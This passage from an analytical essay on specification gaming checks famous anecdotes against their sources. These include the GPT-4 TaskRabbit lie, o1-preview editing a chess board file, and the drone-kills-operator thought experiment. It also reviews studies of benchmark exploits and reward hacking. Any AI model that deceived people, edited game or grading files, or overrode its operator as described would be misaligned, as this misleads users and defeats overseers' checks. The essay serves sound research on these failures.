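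Some early tellers expressed doubts that later retellings left out. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) compared two texts from 1992. In an article with his brother Stuart, Hubert Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is research on neural networks). In a book published the same year, he repeated the story almost word for word but dropped "the legend of".

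The tank story may have started with a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks. Afterwards he said that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only be telling bright from dim. He didn't tell Yudkowsky that anyone checked. Gwern suggests that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who tried at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early study from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images, which would make the mistake in the story hard to make.

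Parts of this reconstruction are weak. Fredkin was recalling a remark from half a century earlier and did not name the speaker. Gwern also treats the lack of any report of failure as a sign that there was none, but secrecy could have hidden a failure as easily as a success. The conclusion that the familiar story has no support is much safer than any account of where it came from.

Some people still believe the tank story because Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told it in a 2011 video. He first described a friend in Italy whose machine had learned to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky said he had looked through the scores and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart. He then said a similar thing had happened with tanks at an American research institution, where someone had developed two rolls of film differently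 and one set of pictures came out slightly darker.

Minsky told the chorale story firsthand, saying that he found the flaw himself. Gwern points out that he gave no institution, names or date for the tank story. Minsky was well placed to hear about such a project, and his detail about the film is unusual, so his version is worth following up. But by 2011 the story had been circulating for at least twenty years, and he could have heard it from someone else's retelling.

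The AI Incident Database also lists the tank legend, as an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". *Report 422* on that incident consists of extracts from Gwern's article. A count of the database's incidents therefore includes one that Gwern thinks probably never happened.

### The wolf and the husky

Gwern's page also includes a 2017 article about a neural network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but learned to look for snow instead. The classifier was real, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built it to fail so that they could test LIME, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relied on. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and they wrote in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally."

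They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow or the background. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so LIME may not account for the whole change.

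The accidental version appears even in a University of California, Irvine article about a talk by Sameer Singh, one of the three researchers. The article says one of his students had built a classifier that "seemed to work—at first" but was only recognizing snow. It doesn't mention that the team chose the pictures to produce this result. Singh may have explained that in the talk, or he may have let his audience discover the flaw for themselves. Either way, readers of the article would think the designer had been careless. The case is no evidence for the designer-error reading, because the team produced the flaw deliberately.

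Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a real accident that would make a better warning. Researchers had used a collection of newsgroup posts to train programs to tell writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. One program correctly classified 94 percent of the posts in the standard test but only 57 percent of a new set of web pages, where guessing would get about 50 percent. Headers and authors' names in the posts had helped reveal which topic each post was about. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had "unwittingly published" programs that would not work beyond this collection.

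### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective" and, when its trainers deducted points for that, destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes his original words, including "We were training it in simulation".

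On 2 June the Society added a correction after Hamilton told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson who also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, or find out who devised the thought experiment, but the only known source for the claim had withdrawn it. Full Fact also reproduces a tweet that presented the events as fact and included the word "simulation" only in an attached screenshot.

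The main error was already there when a senior officer first told this story, speaking as if he had been involved, and later retellings made it worse.

Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". He may be right, since the drone's move from the operator to the tower follows the same pattern as Yudkowsky's heroin example, in which each penalty leads to the next-best method. But a thought experiment is evidence only that people could foresee this kind of failure, not that a real system would fail this way. Before the correction, The War Zone had asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

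### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Boing Boing (2023) gives the popular version of a story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model goes to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and gets a freelancer to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the freelancer asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 decides to make up an excuse.

*The TaskRabbit example*, the Alignment Research Center's own notes on its evaluation, describes the help GPT-4 had. The evaluators told it in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with a $250 balance and a false name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what each page showed.

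The freelancer opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the login. GPT-4 wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this with a statement that GPT-4 could not solve CAPTCHAs but its freelancer could. Hiring a person and asking them to solve the puzzle were therefore both the researchers' ideas.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the freelancer asked whether it was a robot, it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and then told him that it had a vision impairment. The published text contains no instruction to deceive anyone. However, the false name implied that GPT-4 should pass for a person, and the Center withheld the exact wording of its prompts. GPT-4 later gave the freelancer five stars and a tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the run.

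*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay by a critic who read the notes, says they have "More Holes Than Swiss Cheese". That is harsh, since the Center itself disclosed the help GPT-4 received and explained that it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. But the short version of the story had already spread by then. In the full record, a language model lies without being told to, but this is a poor example of an unintended solution because hiring a human was the assigned task.

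### The chess study

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran one of the two experiments behind Uuk and colleagues' rating of reward hacking. They told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human or any of the models. TIME reported that o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, giving itself such an advantage that Stockfish resigned. TechRadar lists other methods, including running a second copy of Stockfish to study its play.

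The models cannot beat this opponent fairly, so they can find little except exploits. The study is useful for learning what a model does when it cannot win honestly, but it cannot show how often the same model would cheat in a game it had some chance of winning.

The published figures for o1-preview's chess hacking changed considerably. The Decoder reported early on, in *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*, that the model hacked the game in all five test runs. In February 2025 TIME reported that it tried to hack in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) cites the revised paper of August 2025, in which o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs, and OpenAI's newer o3, which was not among the models in the February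 reports, hacked in 88 percent and never won fairly.

The change from 37 to 36 percent is negligible, but the drop from five out of five is too large to put down to luck, because at a true rate of 36 percent, five hacks in a row would happen only about 0.6 percent of the time. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, told TIME that o1-preview's rate was higher in preliminary tests and later fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's guardrails. The study excluded those early results. The first headline figure may therefore have been accurate for a version of the model that researchers could no longer test.

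The 88 percent figure also needs care. Ward writes that o3 "hacked" and that o1-preview "attempted" hacks, and if those words reflect different measures, the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the February results, o1-preview attempted about six hacks for every one that succeeded. Ward also notes that the judges disagreed on up to a quarter of the runs and that all the results came from a single task.

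TechRadar's headline says that "o1" cheats, but o1 is a later model than o1-preview, and TIME reported that o1 did not hack. According to Ward, o1 also had an unusually high rate of technical failures, so it may never have got far enough to try.

Critics objected to the word "cheat". López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who calls it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available. The prompt asked the models to "win against a powerful chess engine", and López adds that nobody had properly told them to make only legal moves. The wording clearly had some effect, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not alter the board until the researchers used a prompt that put more emphasis on the opponent's strength.

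Bergstrom's objection is a good argument against blaming the models, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour. In one run, o1-preview wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", so it had distinguished between fair and unfair wins before it edited the file. Repeating the experiment with an explicit instruction to make only legal moves would help show whether the models misunderstood the task or disregarded the rules.

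### What the retellings change

Short retellings tend to keep the surprising act and leave out whatever made it likely, such as the prompt, the debit card or the unbeatable opponent. They add verbs of intention instead, so that a drone "started realizing" something and a chess model acts on "sensing defeat". They also make tests and thought experiments sound like real-world incidents. These changes make the optimizer look more independent than it was, and they are unfair to sceptics, who would look in the set-up for the designer's part.

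The changes don't all favour the same side, though. Retellings turned the wolf classifier from a planned demonstration into a blunder. López put the word "consciousness" in a headline debunking TIME's article, which never claimed the models were conscious. Even Gwern's page describes the robot arm from the Lego experiment as knocking the blocks over, directly above a quotation in which the researchers report that it "flips the brick".

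If only first-hand, documented cases count, the tank and drone stories are excluded. The wolf classifier remains as a demonstration, and the TaskRabbit episode remains as a lie that GPT-4 told while doing its assigned job. The chess study, CoastRunners, GenProg's deleted files, Charles Ofria's organisms and the incidents from METR's own tests also remain. These are more than enough to show that optimizers find unintended solutions. Excluding the tank and the drone doesn't weaken arguments about how often this happens, since neither story included a rate.

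Much of the drama in these stories came from the tank and the drone, because they involved weapons. In most of the older cases that survive, the designers lost little more than time, so most of the documented evidence of harm to outsiders comes from the 2026 incidents.

Gwern also quotes a first-hand account of a similar error, which can replace the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, worked on a project to recognize 54 classes of insects from photographs of specimens in alcohol. Student workers photographed one class at a time, and bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, until a map of the parts of the image it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich, who knew the tank story, wrote that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".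 His remedy was to randomize the order in which the specimens were photographed, which would have worked even if nobody had thought of bubbles.

### Checking a story

A first-hand source is not enough by itself. Hamilton spoke as a participant, and the two accounts of Robert Feldt's braking programs disagree about the bug. A reader who wants to use a story as evidence can check it in five steps:

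1. Follow the citations back to someone who took part, and prefer a record from the time to a later memory.
2. Find out what people gave the optimizer, including the score or prompt, the tools, the access and any steps that a person carried out by hand.
3. Establish whether the episode was an accident, a planned demonstration or a hypothetical.
4. Separate what the logs, files or images show from what anyone infers about motives.
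5. Look for the number of runs, and for corrections or revised figures.

A story that fails one of these steps may still be true, but nobody should count it as evidence until someone supplies what is missing. Hamilton's drone story would have passed the first step until he corrected himself, but it would have failed the second from the start, because The War Zone could not establish when the test took place or what kind of simulation it used.

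## Could a careful engineer have seen them coming?

A careful engineer could have foreseen the kind of problem that bubbles caused in Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier, but hardly the bubbles themselves. Shuffling the specimens, a general precaution, would still have been enough to prevent it.

When a precaution like this exists, sceptics who blame the designer only have to show that a careful engineer would have foreseen the general kind of flaw. Otherwise, they have to show that the engineer would have predicted the particular flaw. People who think foresight is failing have to show both that designers miss the details and that practical general precautions leave gaps.

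The word "careful" is also ambiguous. It can mean what an engineer could do with known methods or what competent engineers do in practice, and the evidence supports different answers for the two meanings.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. They proposed eight sanity checks for a reward. One compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could check this way gave the crash a higher total.

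Suppose a reward gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while a parked car earns none.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points puts the two drives in the right order, but the reward is still far too lenient. A completed trip now earns 1,000 points and a crash halfway costs 500 overall. If p is the share of trips the car completes, driving is worth as much as staying parked when 1,000p − 500(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. That works out at one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the same papers and found that no reward demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the tasks was a racing video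 game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

An engineer could have foreseen these flaws in detail with pencil and paper, before training anything. That is good evidence for the sceptics. Knox and colleagues share the sceptics' outlook, since they think the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent. Still, published researchers designed these rewards, and most failed a test that takes a few minutes.

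Some of the low penalties may have been deliberate. A car that hasn't learned to drive will crash constantly, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, which would keep the final reward correct. They also found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in what the cars learned. They think this may be because researchers adjust their rewards by trial and error, as all eight teams that described their process had done.

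Trial and error can catch only the flaws that appear during the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so a flaw that takes longer to exploit could appear after they have stopped checking. Milder flaws can also survive. Of the 19 publications, 13 rewarded habits that often go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. One of those teams reported that its car fell short of the best racing line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

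Another of the eight checks is whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this is impractical to check by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It is also hardly a check, because it repeats the question the designer was trying to answer, whereas the crash comparison is easy because somebody has already thought of the crash.

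### An experiment with thirty designers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design a reward for a much simpler task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

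Participants could have used a correct reward from the start by giving 1 point when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were at opposite corners.

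One participant, P23, described the main trap exactly, saying that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 points for that state, 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and a small penalty for being both. P23 may have made the remark too late to act on it, or may have thought 0.5 was low enough to be safe.

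Whether 0.5 is low enough depends on the distance to the food. Staying at the water earns roughly 0.45 points a step. When the food is three steps away, traveling back and forth averages about 0.6, so the agent does what P23 wanted. At nine steps, the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of arriving before it gets thirsty again. The average for traveling falls to about 0.4, so the agent does better by staying at the water. P23 had foreseen this kind of flaw, but would have needed this calculation, or a test in the hardest layout, to see that it was present.

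The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. They had an hour and could win a 10-dollar bonus, so their failure rate may be a poor guide to how often experienced engineers would fail with a product at stake. But engineers rarely get a task this simple, with only four numbers to choose and a goal already defined exactly.

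A textbook rule would have prevented every one of these invalid rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whom Booth and colleagues quote, write that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Designers often ignore the rule because an agent that earns points only for final success may take a very long time to earn any. Following the rule caused no such delay in this task, but nearly everyone broke it. The sceptics are therefore right that the errors were avoidable, but they can't assume that trained people will avoid them.

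### Audits of agent benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring, which companies use to compare AI models. Its designers have good reason to be careful, because other people will publish the scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, the scoring could mark a failure as a success or the reverse. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or could not pass despite having it.

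The airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. For these requests, the correct response is to refuse, and the scoring counted a task as passed if the booking records stayed the same. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, beating an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The flaw resembles the one behind GenProg's empty list. Trying each test first on an agent that does nothing or a program that returns nothing would have exposed both flaws.

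The designers of another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, clearly foresaw that agents might tamper with its tests, because they kept them in a password-protected archive. The precaution failed because an agent could replace the files in the archive without knowing the password, and so score 100 percent without solving anything.

In OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section broke because real websites changed after the benchmark's release. A reviewer could not have found those faults at release because they did not exist yet. But anyone could have predicted that websites would change, and using saved copies would have prevented the problem. The flaw made agents look worse than they were, which shows that scoring errors don't always help the optimizer.

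Almost a year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack, an AI system that looks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. Zhu and colleagues had already audited four of the ten. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

All 219 flaws belong to eight classes that Wang and colleagues had drawn up from earlier incidents. Those classes also guided BenchJack's search, so it was unlikely to find any other kind of flaw. The audit is therefore better evidence that designers keep making known, foreseeable kinds of mistakes than that new kinds are rare.

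Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Several of the benchmark-wide flaws arose because the agent shared an environment with the program that graded it, so it could interfere with the grading. Keeping the two apart is an old rule of security engineering, and an engineer can follow it without guessing what an agent will try. But to find a flaw in a single task, somebody usually has to think about that particular task.

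Attempts at repair showed a similar split. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and almost every patch stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack searched again, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Those four benchmarks already had sounder designs, and after three rounds of patching and searching, fewer than 10 percent of their tasks were still exploitable. BenchJack found no more exploits in two of them. For the benchmarks outside these four, Wang and colleagues concluded that the flaws were "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs.

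These audits looked at prominent benchmarks, which may not be typical. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) covers a broader set of 1,860 command-line tasks, which researchers tested with agents instructed to pass without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round of tests on the 395 most suspicious tasks, the researchers confirmed exploits in 331 tasks, or 18 percent of the full set. A stronger search might find more, but the other 82 percent had no confirmed exploit even though the agents were trying to cheat. This fits the sceptics' view that a designer can often get a task right.

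### Why catchable flaws still get through

A careful engineer who would probably catch any given flaw in a large project will still probably miss at least one. Sceptics tend to overlook this when they reason that an engineer careful enough to catch one flaw would have caught them all. Suppose a specification has 40 flaws, and a review has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The review misses two on average, and the chance that it catches all 40 is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent.

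If the optimizer then uses one of the remaining flaws, a critic can truthfully say that a review of that quality catches such a flaw 19 times out of 20, and would say the same about any of the other 39. But the review was still likely to miss at least one flaw, even though each was easy to catch.

Forty is a reasonable number. The 219 flaws BenchJack found average about 22 per benchmark, and these remained after whatever checking the designers had done. With 22 flaws and the same quality of review, the chance of missing at least one is about 68 percent.

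Sceptics can answer that a careful engineer would check again. A second, independent review of the same quality leaves about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the 40 flaws remains, and a third leaves about a 0.5 percent chance. Three reviews are a small burden compared with a serious accident, so on these assumptions a designer has little excuse for stopping after one.

That result, however, depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that any reviewer catches 38 of the flaws 99.5 percent of the time and the other two only 10 percent of the time, because people with the same training don't think to look there. The average catch rate is still 95 percent, and one review still leaves about two flaws. But three reviews leave about 1.5, and the chance that at least one remains is 93 percent. William Punch's physicists probably had this problem, since a second physicist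 would have been no more likely than the first to test a heap of atoms at a single point.

A reviewer with different habits helps in that case, and this can be an automated search. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its language models, describes such a search in coding tasks where the model had to fix a bug and pass a set of tests. The team knew from early experiments that models sometimes looked up the published fix instead of working it out. Before training, the engineers deleted files that could reveal a solution, removed later versions of the code from its history, and cut off network access. They then used a "hack agent" to look for any remaining ways to cheat.

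The hack agent found many routes that the team had neither seen in training nor covered in its cleanup. The engineers closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated this until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment. They kept auditing during training, and the share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent, though this counts only cheating the auditors could detect. The cleanup was not the only reason the share stayed low, because the grader also gave no reward for confirmed cheating with leaked answers.

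Sceptics can cite this as a practical form of the rehearsal they recommend instead of foresight. But it also shows that Xiaomi's engineers did not foresee many of the routes, even though they were looking for leaks and had examples to guide them. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that a model may find new shortcuts as training changes it.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. A company in that position has to choose between training on environments it hasn't finished checking and training on fewer environments. If it chooses the first, the flaws that get through are foreseen, but they don't come from carelessness in the ordinary sense.

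### Hindsight in readers and designers

Readers usually learn about a flaw and its explanation together. Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), suggest that this makes them poor judges of whether anyone could have predicted the flaw. According to the explainer *Hindsight bias*, students in the best-known part read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told each of four groups that the conflict had ended differently, in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. He told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. The students then gave the probability they would have assigned to each of the four outcomes.

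At most one of the four groups had heard the truth. People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they had heard, whether or not it was true or likely. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff found that people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome. In a third, they overestimated what other people had known.

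The result about false outcomes matters here because generations of readers have seen an obvious blunder in the story of the tank classifier, which probably never happened.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication record, lists one success, which reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered study from 2025. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues gives firmer support for hindsight bias, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more predictable than someone who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the bias. The bias is real but moderate, and too small to explain every case in which a flaw looks obvious.

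Finding a remedy is harder. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, show smaller effects. Work by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977 gives some support to asking people how they would have explained the opposite result. A reader can try this with the carbon atoms by asking whether it would have seemed just as obvious for the search to move the atoms infinitely far apart, or to find a gap at one unusual angle between them. Someone who answers yes every time has foreseen that the model would fail somewhere, but has not foreseen how it would fail.

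The bias can have serious consequences when people assign blame. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of the research, describes an Italian court that sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison. They had assessed the danger six days before an earthquake killed 300 people. The review suggests that the court overestimated what the defendants could have known because it knew the earthquake had happened. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

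Designers may understate how predictable their mistakes were, because a mistake that nobody could have foreseen does less damage to a reputation than one a colleague would have spotted, and may also be easier to defend in court. But designers are also subject to hindsight bias, which should make their mistakes look more predictable in retrospect than they were. Dietterich's harsh judgement of his own error may be an example. A designer's later testimony is therefore open to two opposing biases, and nobody can say which is stronger in a given case.

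The leeway Lehman and colleagues ask for is reasonable for the carbon atoms, because there were very many things a physicist might have tested. It would be much less reasonable for a driving reward that scores a crash higher than staying parked, because the designer could have calculated this in advance. How much leeway a designer deserves depends on how much work a check would have taken and whether anything at the time suggested it was needed.

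In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 first-hand cases from across machine learning and say that such solutions surprise even experts. But the cases in both collections were selected for being surprising, and the researchers described them after learning what had happened, so more stories like these won't settle whether a careful engineer could have foreseen the solutions. A designer's actions at the time are better evidence. Robert Feldt suspected his own algorithm before he suspected the simulator, so he probably didn't expect the simulator to fail, though another engineer might have.

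### Writing the predictions down first

A fair test would collect predictions before anyone knows the result. Several engineers would study a specification for a fixed time and list every exploit they expect, with a probability for each. Someone else would seal the lists and run the optimizer. Judges who don't know who wrote each list would then compare the lists with what the optimizer found, counting matches to the general type of exploit separately from matches to its details.

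The scoring would have to penalize false alarms, or an engineer could do well by writing "the simulator has a bug" every time. For the same reason, some specifications should be ones in which an earlier search found no flaw. The test would also need new tasks, because too many engineers have heard about the boat in CoastRunners.

No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which recorded its predictions before training. Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, and one accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer to 63 percent of the problems. Lyu and colleagues used 14 known patterns of this kind and tried to predict which one the model would exploit first.

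They predict which pattern the model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the model gives 256 answers in each training step. A pattern that appears in 4 percent of them and is accepted 60 percent of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time earns about two. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

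In each of the 12 runs of the main experiment where the model exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest product. The judge's error rate alone identified the right pattern in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs and were right in nine.

This foresight is impressively detailed, but Lyu and colleagues already had the list of 14 patterns, and their detectors looked for nothing else. The researchers also had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data. In the original model, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation. The study shows that engineers can predict which known flaw a model will use first if they can measure the right quantities. It does not test the harder question in dispute, which is whether they could have written the list.

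Other studies fall short of the test for different reasons. Deng and colleagues predict when cheating will appear in at least half of a model's attempts, with a typical error of 11.3 percent, but only for two loopholes they already knew about. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), designers plant exploits in a set of tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The designers have a list of flaws before the run, as the test requires, but they created those flaws on purpose.

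Xiaomi's engineers nearly ran the test by accident. Their cleanup rules amounted to a written list of the leaks they expected, and the hack agent then found many that were not on it. But *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report how many leaks the rules had already closed, so we can't calculate what share of the leaks the engineers foresaw.

Any company that cleans up its training environments in this way could supply the missing figure by dating its list and counting both groups. It could also run the optimizer on the specification with and without the engineers' precautions. If the engineers predicted few exploits in detail but their precautions blocked nearly all of them, foreseeing the kinds of exploit would have been enough. If many exploits still worked despite the precautions, the sceptics would have to show that a more careful team would have stopped them.

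## Do stronger optimizers exploit more flaws?

If designers' foresight fails as optimizers get stronger, a stronger optimizer should exploit more flaws in the same specification. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction since 2022, but their results conflict, largely because they made optimizers stronger in different ways.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, how long it trained, and how precisely it could observe and act. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In a traffic simulation, for example, the agent drove a car joining a motorway. The flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true aim was a short average journey time.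 Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Some of these shifts came abruptly at a certain level of capability, so a designer who had tested only weaker agents would have had no warning.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton got a different result for size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the judge, in place of humans, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. The judge's score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Larger imitations withstood optimization better. But when the team optimized a language model about five times the usual size, the judge's score peaked after roughly the same amount of drift from the starting model, and the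 harm from further optimization was not noticeably worse.

### Training for reward

Companies now teach language models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that pass. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how this training affects specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has a batch of small tasks to complete, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The information available to the model shows that a check will look only for an answer in the right format, and the model games the specification if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In two others,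 the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, but one test expects a wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass them all.

They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with training of this kind. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a model that had gamed 20 percent of the time would rise to between 26 and 54 percent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of reward-trained models, so the two models differed less to begin with. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Developers do much of this training on coding problems, which may explain the larger increase there.

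This is good evidence that reward training matters, since both models in a pair share an origin and faced the same flaws. But it does not show how much of the increase comes from a greater willingness to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in complicated settings to be able to game them. Suppose the first model gets far enough to use a flaw in 40 percent of its runs, the second in 80 percent, and each uses it half the time it can. The rate of gaming doubles from 20 to 40 percent even though neither model is more inclined to cheat. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing exploits that take little skill, but could not remove it.

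They also varied how much a model reasoned before acting, which increases the amount of search without changing the model or its training. All six models they tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the effect was weak. The margins of error overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more when they did no reasoning at all. How long a model reasons is one of the less important variables for a designer to watch.

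Reward training had a clearer effect in a 2026 study. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Several of the puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Training on the observed reward raised it without improving the hidden reward, and sometimes made the hidden reward worse. This happened in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

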